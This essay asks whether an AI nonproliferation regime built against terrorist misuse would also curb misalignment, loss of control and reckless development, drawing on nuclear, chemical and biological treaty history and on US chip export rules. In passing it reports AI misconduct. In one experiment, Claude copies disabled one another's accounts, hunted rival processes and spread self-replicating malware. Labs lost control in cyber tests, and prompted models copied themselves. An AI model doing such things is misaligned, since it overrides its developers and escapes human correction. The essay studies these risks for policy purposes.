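# Can an AI nonproliferation regime built against misuse also reduce the risks from AI systems themselves?

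## The two kinds of threat and the regime in question

A nonproliferation regime is a system of treaties, export rules and inspections meant to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. The best-known one covers nuclear weapons and centers on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Researchers and former officials have proposed similar arrangements for artificial intelligence (AI). In these proposals, the signatories are the states that join and the companies under their jurisdiction. The outsiders are the terrorist groups, criminals and small hostile states that the signatories want to keep from getting the capability.

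*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out one such plan. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant with its rules. The plan extends existing export controls, which are meant to curb misuse of AI, especially by non-allied states.

In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, lists several ways in which AI differs from the subjects of earlier arms control. One is that arms control dealt chiefly with states that threaten other states, while AI adds threats from non-state groups and from AI systems that pursue aims their creators never intended. An agreement designed around terrorists may or may not also protect against such systems.

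### Four dangers

Misuse is harm that a person or group causes on purpose with an AI system that does what they ask. In one example, reported by Smith (2025) in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, said it had disrupted a large cyberattack that AI carried out with little human intervention. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers later abuse of Claude, between December 2025 and August 2026. It emphasizes AI's discovery of new ways to break into computers less than its help at every stage of an attack, which lets attackers work faster, on more targets and with fewer resources.

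Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. It can arise because the goal people set is a poor stand-in for what they want, or because the system learns the wrong lesson from good examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of the second cause. Researchers trained an agent (an AI system that acts on its own over many steps) to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

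A more worrying example comes from an Anthropic experiment that SecurityWeek describes. Three copies of one Claude model each had the ordinary programming job of translating a shared piece of software into a different language. At the start, none had any information about the others. Within four hours, every copy was treating the others as deliberate obstruction. Without being asked to, the copies disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that hunted down rival processes, and deployed self-replicating malware. Misalignment in this sense differs from what *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as intended but has no unintended goal behind its behavior.

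Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, an agent might copy itself onto thousands of computers, with no one able to find every copy. Nothing on that scale has happened. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) lists break-ins and breakouts by AI agents as having already occurred, and full escape as still hypothetical. OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted losing control of models during cybersecurity tests (ITPro, *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*).

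Misalignment and loss of control are different, though easily confused. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) observe that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but a misaligned one may too, if the safety measures around it are good enough. People can also lose control without any AI rebelling, when companies and armies hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back.

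Reckless development is building or running advanced AI with less caution than the danger to others calls for. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine officials who accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI because they would otherwise fall behind a rival. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Even a ten percent risk is more than thirty thousand times that. These officials intend no harm, and most of the people whose lives they put at risk live in other countries.

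The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Cases of misuse have already been documented. For loss of control, Uuk and colleagues rated 19 empirical studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate, and called the risk "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence and not a probability. None of the studies scored well on how closely it matched real working conditions, and the models they tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, which is old for this field. Some of the gap in evidence may never close, because no responsible laboratory can stage a realistic catastrophe. The limited evidence is therefore a weak reason to leave loss of control out of a treaty.

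### What a regime against misuse takes for granted

The dangers depend largely on who holds the AI system. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Someone who only has an account with an AI company can use the model but does not hold it. The four dangers compare as follows.

| Danger | Who causes the harm | Where the system is at that moment | Is its holder inside the agreement? |
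|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by an outsider | A person or group, on purpose | On the outsider's own or rented machines, or on a company's servers that the outsider reaches through an account | No if the outsider has the weights; yes if the outsider only has an account |
| Misalignment | The AI system, against its developers' intent | Wherever people train or run it, often the developer's own data center | Usually yes |
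| Loss of control | The AI system, or the people who came to depend on it | At first where its developer runs it; after an escape, possibly on strangers' machines | Yes at first; after an escape perhaps nobody is in charge of it |
| Reckless development by a signatory | A company or state, through want of care | In that company's or state's own facilities | Yes |

A regime against misuse allows some actors to have a capability and denies it to others. This is enough to prevent disaster if two assumptions hold. The first is that the signatories are trustworthy, meaning that they intend no catastrophic harm and take proper care. The second is that the system is obedient and does what its holder wants and nothing worse. If both are true, disaster can come only from someone other than a signatory getting hold of a dangerous system.

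Misalignment breaks the assumption of obedience, since a misaligned system can cause harm even when it is in the right place and the right people hold it. Reckless development breaks the assumption about the holder. Loss of control often breaks both, because a disobedient system is most likely to escape through a developer that took too few precautions. A signatory that deliberately used its AI against a neighbor would also break the assumption about the holder, even though its system obeyed.

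A definition can include the assumption about the holder without stating it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, separates the two main threats by who has bad intent, the user in misuse or the AI system in misalignment. This distinction helps engineers choose defenses. But both definitions measure harm against the developer's intent, so a developer or government that builds a system to do damage fits neither. The omission hardly matters for a company planning its own safety work, but a treaty among developers' governments has to deal with it.

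Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI systems plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that faithfully serves human goals can serve terrible ones. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. In the meantime, the better engineers get at making systems obey, the more depends on who gives the orders. This is a real argument for nonproliferation, but it also means that the case for restricting access is strongest when the danger from the systems themselves is smallest.

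### When a person sets an agent loose

One case belongs to both classes. Suppose someone takes a capable agent with no safeguards, tells it to survive and spread, and connects it to the internet. This starts as misuse, because a person acts on purpose and the system follows instructions. A week later it may have become loss of control, with the agent running on other people's machines and even the person who released it unable to stop it.

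The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for this possibility and lists motives such as malice, a belief that humans ought to have less control over AI, and emotional attachment to AI systems. Such attachment could lead people to remove restrictions for what they consider ethical reasons. People with these motives could work for a signatory's leading laboratory, so they need not be outsiders in the treaty's sense. It is very uncertain how many such people exist and whether they could direct a future system in this way.

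The first edition of the same survey, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sorted loss-of-control scenarios by whether the AI system actively undermines control and whether somebody designed or instructed it to. Most research had focused on systems that actively undermine control without having been designed or instructed to, and Uuk and colleagues assess only those scenarios.

The limited evidence suggests that instructions can do much to make a model replicate itself. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes experiments in which Xudong Pan, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested 32 AI models. Eleven copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Euronews' *Anthropic warns AI models will soon self-replicate on their own* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in October 2026 that models might be only months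 away from being able to spread onto household devices such as smart ovens and televisions. An agent spread across such devices would have no central point where it could be switched off. However, Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes an expert who detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the warning.

The two threats can also combine in the other direction. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights. They expect defenses against each threat to remain useful in such combinations. But a regime that works by denying people the system can help against deliberate release only before it happens, because once the agent is out, no one holds it.

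### The design in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published the most explicit design of a regime against misuse in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They name three threats to national security (rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems) and propose deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness in response.

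Deterrence is for rival states. Under what the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each great power holds back from a bid for dominance because the others threaten to sabotage its project. Nonproliferation is for rogue actors, by which the paper means terrorist groups and small pariah states. Deterrence works by influencing intentions, and rogue actors are too unpredictable for that, so states must limit their capabilities instead. Hendrycks and colleagues point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with a chemical weapon in 1995, despite limited expertise. With AI guidance, such a group could do far more harm. Competitiveness covers what a state does to strengthen itself, from building chip factories at home to setting legal rules for AI agents.

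Nonproliferation works through three levers:

- Chip security (the paper's term is "compute security", compute being the processing power that AI needs) means knowing where high-end AI chips are and stopping smugglers.
- Information security protects model weights and research ideas from theft and leaks.
- AI security puts safeguards on the models themselves, such as refusals, filters and identity checks, so that a terrorist with an account gets no help.

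The argument is that rivals could cooperate on all this out of self-interest, because none of them gains when a terrorist group acquires such tools. The regime is not designed to keep advanced AI from the great powers. Its information security, for instance, is meant to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider protection against a superpower's spies implausible. Several states would therefore keep the most dangerous systems.

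The paper spreads the third threat, uncontrolled AI, across all three responses. A closing table lists "unleashed AI agents", meaning agents released deliberately, under nonproliferation, along with terrorism. The gradual surrender of decisions to machines comes under competitiveness. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, comes under deterrence. According to the paper, a state that started such a process at full speed would most likely lose control of it. The table has no row for an individual misaligned system in everyday use.

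The third lever, AI security, does cover such systems, with measures against loss of control alongside the filters against terrorists. Developers would shape a model's values, limit its hacking ability, cut its connections to the outside world, and monitor it for deception, with human reviewers as a last check. These measures apply to the signatories' own laboratories and deny nothing to outsiders. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that competition between states can make such precautions a lower priority. By including both kinds of measures under AI security, they avoid treating the two kinds of threat as entirely separate. Shorter accounts make the threats look more separate. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents AI security simply as a way to detect and prevent malicious use.

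### The question

Even if such a regime worked as planned, and no terrorist ever obtained a smuggled chip, a stolen model or a useful answer from an AI system, the signatories would still be developing the most capable systems under pressure from one another. A terrorist needs only a fixed level of capability, such as enough help for a novice to make a pathogen, so a control can set a permanent threshold there. But the danger from a system that resists correction is likely to grow with each more capable generation.

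Parts of the regime could still affect that danger. If chips are scarce, fewer developers might be in a position to make a fatal mistake. Security against theft of a model might also stop the model from escaping. The chip records that inspectors compile to catch smugglers might one day help signatories check on each other, if they agreed to it. These are conjectures, and each measure could fail or even backfire. Which parts of a regime against misuse would reduce the risks from misalignment, loss of control and reckless development, how would they do so, and what would the signatories have to add?

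## What earlier weapons treaties required of their own members

Proposals for an AI regime rely on the history of nuclear, chemical and biological arms control. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, and write that the Non-Proliferation Treaty "united powers to keep fissile material out of terrorists' hands". Fissile material is the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a nuclear weapon. This misdescribes the treaty, which is about states rather than terrorists. Governments dealt with nuclear terrorism and accidents in separate, mostly later agreements. The treaty itself put very few duties on the countries that already had nuclear weapons.

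### The nuclear bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify, and every other member counts as non-nuclear. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined.

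Non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to make nuclear weapons, accept them from anyone or seek help in building them. They also open all their peaceful nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that no nuclear material is diverted to weapons. In nuclear law these checks are called "safeguards", which are unrelated to the safeguards on AI models. In return, non-nuclear members keep the right to civil nuclear technology, and the more advanced members are supposed to help them with it.

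Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help a non-nuclear state acquire them. They may keep the weapons they have and build more. The only article that addresses their arsenals, Article VI, obliges every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline or numerical limit and provides for no inspection. The world's stock of warheads kept growing for eighteen years after the signing, to about 70,000 in 1986. The other members could not have tightened the rule on their own, because any amendment needs the approval of all five.

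Inspections are just as lopsided. According to the IAEA, the NPT does not require the five to conclude safeguards agreements. Each has volunteered a list of facilities from which the agency may pick some to inspect. The British Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Voluntary Offer Agreement* says they did so because other countries feared that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The offers were a gesture toward fair competition, and outsiders learn little about weapons from them. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, lists the sites under safeguards in 2022: one storage facility each in the United States and Russia, a power reactor and an enrichment plant in China, and three sites each in France and Britain. The five may also withdraw material from inspection, an option that the IAEA's findings for 2024 expressly allow for, as reported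 by Nuclear Engineering International. Non-nuclear members must have a safeguards agreement, and by the IAEA's count only three still lacked one in mid-2025.

The treaty has achieved its own aim fairly well. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. American security guarantees to allies surely deserve part of the credit. But the bargain is under strain. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that on May 22, 2026, a third review conference in a row ended without an agreed text. The United States insisted on a line that Iran may never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer included a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous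 for this regime". Even a treaty that demands little of powerful countries needs the cooperation of the countries it restricts, and those countries pay attention to how the powerful ones behave.

### Keeping weapons from terrorists

A nuclear power that gave a bomb to a terrorist group would break the NPT, because Article I forbids transfers to "any recipient whatsoever". But no article obliges a member to guard its plutonium against thieves or to prosecute smugglers. IAEA inspectors look for diversion by the government they are inspecting. They may discover a theft through their accounts, but the government is responsible for preventing it.

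The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, filled part of this gap. At first it mainly set security standards for material in international transport. An amendment in force since 2016 also requires countries to protect nuclear facilities and material in domestic use, storage and transport. The convention still does not cover military material, which would be at least as useful to a terrorist as civilian material.

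UN Security Council *Resolution 1540* (2004) imposed the broadest duties. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that it passed unanimously and binds every UN member. States must not support non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must outlaw such attempts. They must also account for dangerous materials, protect them physically, and police their borders and exports. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament program of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, says the resolution was meant to close the gaps that existing weapons law had left around non-state actors. The Security Council's five permanent members, who are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, discussed the American draft for months before the ten elected members joined in.

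Resolution 1540 requires the great powers to secure what they hold, but allows them to hold as much as before. Each government judges for itself which measures are "appropriate" and "effective", and reports to a committee. The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under the lawful authority of any state, so its prohibitions do not cover a government's own weapons scientists.

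This is a closer precedent than the NPT for the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Rival powers agreed on it because none of them wanted terrorists to have nuclear weapons. The paper also cites a good practical example, the Nunn–Lugar program, through which the United States helped secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet collapse. The program showed that one nuclear power can help another secure dangerous material. However, Russia was then short of money and unable to compete in an arms race, and it let the original agreement lapse in 2013.

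### Separate law for accidents

In April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor during a safety test. No nuclear material had been stolen, and the Soviet Union was a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT and one of the three governments that kept the treaty's documents. The NPT had no provisions for such an accident. The Soviet government admitted it only two days later, after a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout.

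After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments took five months to agree on conventions on early notification of accidents and mutual help, and eight years to agree on rules for preventing accidents. The Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) requires its members to have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, to assess the safety of each plant before it starts, and to prepare for emergencies. It binds the five nuclear-weapon states on the same terms as other members, but it covers only civil power plants on land, not weapons factories or submarine reactors.

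The Convention on Nuclear Safety relies on peer review. Roughly every three years, each member writes a report on its own plants, and the others read it and ask questions at a meeting. No inspectors check the report, and the worst consequence of a poor one is embarrassment. Japan had been through several rounds of review before the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011, while its regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Switzerland then proposed a binding duty to upgrade older plants. The United States and other countries opposed it, and in 2015 the members adopted a nonbinding declaration instead.

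In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to guard against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and to warn each other at once of any incident that might set off a war. Each side would improve its precautions "as it deems necessary". The agreement is encouraging for AI in one respect, since two hostile governments recognized that carelessness by either could kill people in both countries. But it did not let either side check the other's precautions, and a promise that lets each side decide how careful to be offers little protection against a rival that is not careful enough.

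### Two treaties that bind every member alike

The NPT is unusual among treaties on weapons of mass destruction in having two classes of member. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids all of its 193 members to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Members must declare any weapons and production plants they have and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

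The OPCW also inspects the civilian chemical industry. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, describes the OPCW's strongest power, the challenge inspection. A member that suspects another of violating the convention can have inspectors sent at twelve hours' notice, and the suspected member may not refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how a great power would respond.

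The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also binds everyone alike, but it has no inspectors. When Wasil and colleagues wrote, three full-time staff supported 187 member states, which were supposed to report yearly on their laboratories and disease outbreaks. Negotiators worked on an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the result in 2001, raising two objections that an AI company could also raise today. It argued that a cheat could still hide in undeclared laboratories and, as Wasil and colleagues also note, that inspections could expose companies' secrets.

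The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, and broke it from the start. In 1973, a year after signing, it set up Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian enterprise and secretly developed biological weapons. Its staff grew to more than 50,000 people, who produced anthrax and smallpox in huge quantities and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned the program's scale only when two senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

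The program's best-known victims were Soviet citizens. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Alibek later wrote that a worker had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States demanded an explanation in 1980, but the convention gave it no way to inspect the site. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had at first found the meat story plausible, led a team to the city after the Soviet collapse. The team found that on the day of the leak, most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

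Sverdlovsk is the closest of these cases to reckless AI development. The Soviet government did not mean to harm the city's people, but it ran a dangerous program in secret, and the secrecy that hid its breach of the treaty also kept out anyone who might have questioned the safety procedures. Obeying the convention would have prevented the accident, even though it contains no rules on air filters, because a laboratory without weapons-grade anthrax cannot leak any. A treaty that forbids everyone to hold a dangerous thing therefore also protects against accidents with it, but if its leading members may keep the thing, they must add safety rules and some means of checking them to get that protection.

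### How members broke the rules

Besides the Soviet case, Wasil and colleagues describe breaches of four other arrangements.

| Agreement | Means of checking | Breach | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, through the IAEA | Inspections in non-nuclear states | Iran's secret nuclear program | An exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002; inspectors then found violations | UN sanctions and the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018 |
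| New START, between the United States and Russia | Inspections, satellites and exchange of data | Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 | Russia refused openly | The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas; both said they would keep to the limits on warheads |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine and short-notice inspections | Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | OPCW investigations | The OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021; Russia shielded it at the Security Council |
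| Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary system of export controls | Exchange of information | Russia blocked updates to the control lists, according to its critics | In the members' own meetings | Other states set up controls outside the arrangement, which has no way to expel a member |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and the case of the Biological Weapons Convention supports this. The other cases suggest that verification alone is not enough. In Iran, as in the Soviet Union, the first public evidence came from people with a grudge or a guilty conscience, and inspectors were most useful afterward, when they knew where to look. This is an argument for protecting whistleblowers in AI laboratories as well as for counting chips.

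In the disputes over New START and Syria, the facts were clear, but enforcement failed because a great power was either the offender or the offender's protector. The IAEA cannot punish anyone. It reports to the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto. Those five include the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, so a similar agency for AI could embarrass them but could hardly force them to do anything.

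### The case for "NPT+"

The history can also support a more favorable view of nonproliferation. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that only one kind of multilateral arrangement for powerful technologies with military uses has strong precedent, which they call "NPT+". A small group of great powers keeps the technology, stops it from spreading and agrees on norms for using it, while everyone else gets economic benefits in compensation. For AI, those benefits could include using advanced models through an account, without holding them.

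A nonproliferation regime is easier to set up than most because it preserves the lead of the states whose support it needs. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. Inspectors mostly need to track goods that cross borders, which is less intrusive than watching what a great power does inside its own laboratories. But leaving those laboratories unwatched is a serious drawback if the danger arises inside them.

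Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which the great powers restricted their own development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They do not count the Biological Weapons Convention, because its strongest members had nuclear weapons and thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to them. A ban even helped these states by denying poorer ones a cheap means of mass destruction. The United States accepted treaty limits on missile defense in 1972, when the technology barely worked, and withdrew once the technology looked more promising.

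The same explanation probably fits chemical weapons, which nuclear powers could also do without. But it is a little too convenient, because whenever a ban holds, one can say afterward that the weapon was not worth much, and with so few cases that claim is hard to disprove. Emery-Xu and colleagues also understate how much inspection the great powers have tolerated. For START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, they list only "National Technical Means", meaning satellites and other remote sensors. Wasil and colleagues describe routine and short-notice visits under that treaty, and foreign inspectors stationed around the clock at certain sites, where they checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Great powers have therefore let rivals into their most sensitive facilities, but they did so to count familiar kinds of weapons, which is easier than judging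 what an unfinished AI system will be able to do.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think AI may differ from nuclear weapons in several ways. Only specialists handle enriched uranium, while billions of people use AI. Software is also easy to copy. Chips are the nearest counterpart to uranium, but if ordinary economies need the same chips as the most dangerous AI projects, other countries will not accept being denied them.

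Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI to be whether the danger levels off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, an extra warhead was worth little, so they could agree on cuts. The danger from AI might level off too. If developers learned to build systems that reliably do what people intend, they would have little reason to risk an unproven design for a modest gain in ability, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think nonproliferation could then be enough for safety. But if taking a risk always brings a further advantage, members of the club will keep taking risks, and eventually one of those risks will go wrong.

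Suppose, for illustration, that the first generation of very advanced AI has a one percent chance of causing catastrophe. If that chance halves with each later generation, the total risk stays below two percent, however long development continues. If it stays at one percent per generation, the total risk passes fifty percent by the sixty-ninth generation and keeps rising toward 100 percent.

Even the nuclear race was slow to level off. By the late 1960s, the Soviet Union could retaliate against a first strike, yet its arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s. AI developers have a further reason to continue that missile builders lacked. AI has civilian as well as military uses, so states will want better systems even after they feel secure, a point Emery-Xu and colleagues mention only in a footnote.

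## Controls on AI chips

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. Chips are also easier to track than software because they can't be copied as software can. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to track every high-end AI chip. Part of such a system already exists, because the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

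### From the factory to the cloud customer

If a data center company in Singapore wanted to buy ten thousand chips, the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* would have the seller first apply for a license, identifying the chips, the buyer and any transfer the buyer intends. In the United States, the seller would apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Companies with a good record might not need a license if they report every resale and relocation. Either way, the government would have an inventory of who should have which chips, and where.

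Inspectors would then have to verify the inventory by visiting the data center and counting the chips, which export officials call an end-use check. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras could show that the chips were still there, and inspectors could use satellite images to look for undeclared data centers. If the owner reported that some chips had broken or become obsolete, inspectors would confirm that the owner had scrapped them rather than resold them.

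Enforcement today falls well short of this. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, equal in computing power to one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers. The figure is uncertain because investigators only know about the smuggling they have detected. A chip may change hands several times before it reaches the user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Jacob Feldgoise, who studies the problem at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner he thinks enforcement can break up large smuggling rings but could never stop smuggling altogether.

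AI chips could help by reporting their location. In the most promising method, a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometers away. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, finds that software alone could do this fairly cheaply, and suggests combining it with a central registry of chips.

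CSET's researchers compared timed signals with in-person, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and other kinds of geolocation. They judged only timed signals and in-person inspections to be secure and accurate enough. They also simulated more than ten million scenarios, and in-person inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. But according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of timed signals at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. Timed signals also don't show who is using a chip.

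Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its own location tool. It gave no starting date. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check for exported chips. The US chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of that association, privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could meet the requirements.

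In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal training, notes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips before they arrive.

A stronger measure is periodic authorization, under which a chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new cryptographic signature from an authority. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Apple's ability to disable a stolen iPhone. Chips could also be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would make it hard to assemble a large cluster in secret, or to run finished models but not train new ones. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect any of these measures to be perfectly secure. Periodic authorization would also be politically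 difficult, because buyers abroad would know that whoever issues the signatures could switch off their data centers.

Finally, a person can use chips without owning any. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network did not count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not legally buy the chips could therefore rent them in a third country. Closing this gap means requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and their customers' owners.

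### The American rule of November 2026

BIS moved to close the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said that the rule should stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the main provision requires a license to export advanced AI chips to any country if the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

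"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip rates about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. Data centers that work as one system count together, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting up the work. The rule also applies when a data center takes on such customers after it has bought its chips.

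Exporters now also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that chips will be smuggled out of those countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed. *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China threatened to retaliate.

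This rule targets companies in a rival state and has little to do with terrorists. Its threshold exempts smaller customers. Hendrycks and colleagues would have China help keep chips from terrorist groups, but China is the main country that American law tries to keep from getting the best chips. Even the paper's own example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes its chips to China. A regime that needs China's help to track chips would have to settle which chips China may have.

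American policy on that question has changed within a single year. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that the government would refuse licenses to sell China the Nvidia H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, and replaced it with case-by-case review. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exports may not exceed half of the computing power that goes to American customers, the chips must not serve military ends, and the applicant must describe how the buyer checks its remote users. A buyer could meet all of these conditions and still be careless with the AI systems it trains.

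### Falling costs

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, objects to using controls like these against terrorists. She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most capable AI systems at a given time, whatever they can do. A fixed-capability target covers any system that reaches a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox.

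The cost of building the best AI system keeps rising. But once a developer has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly, because researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Misuse requires only a fixed level of ability, since a terrorist who wants smallpox does not need the best AI. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

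A simple formula gives the size of the effect. Let C₀ be the number of computing operations that the first developer needed to train a model with some dangerous ability, and let g be the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After t years, the same ability takes

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ operations.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that g is about 6. If the first developer needed 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), the requirement falls as follows. The last column assumes eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server, running at 40 percent of their rated speed.

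| Years after the first model | Operations needed | Training time on eight H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | About 1,000 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 4.6 years |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²² | About 47 days |

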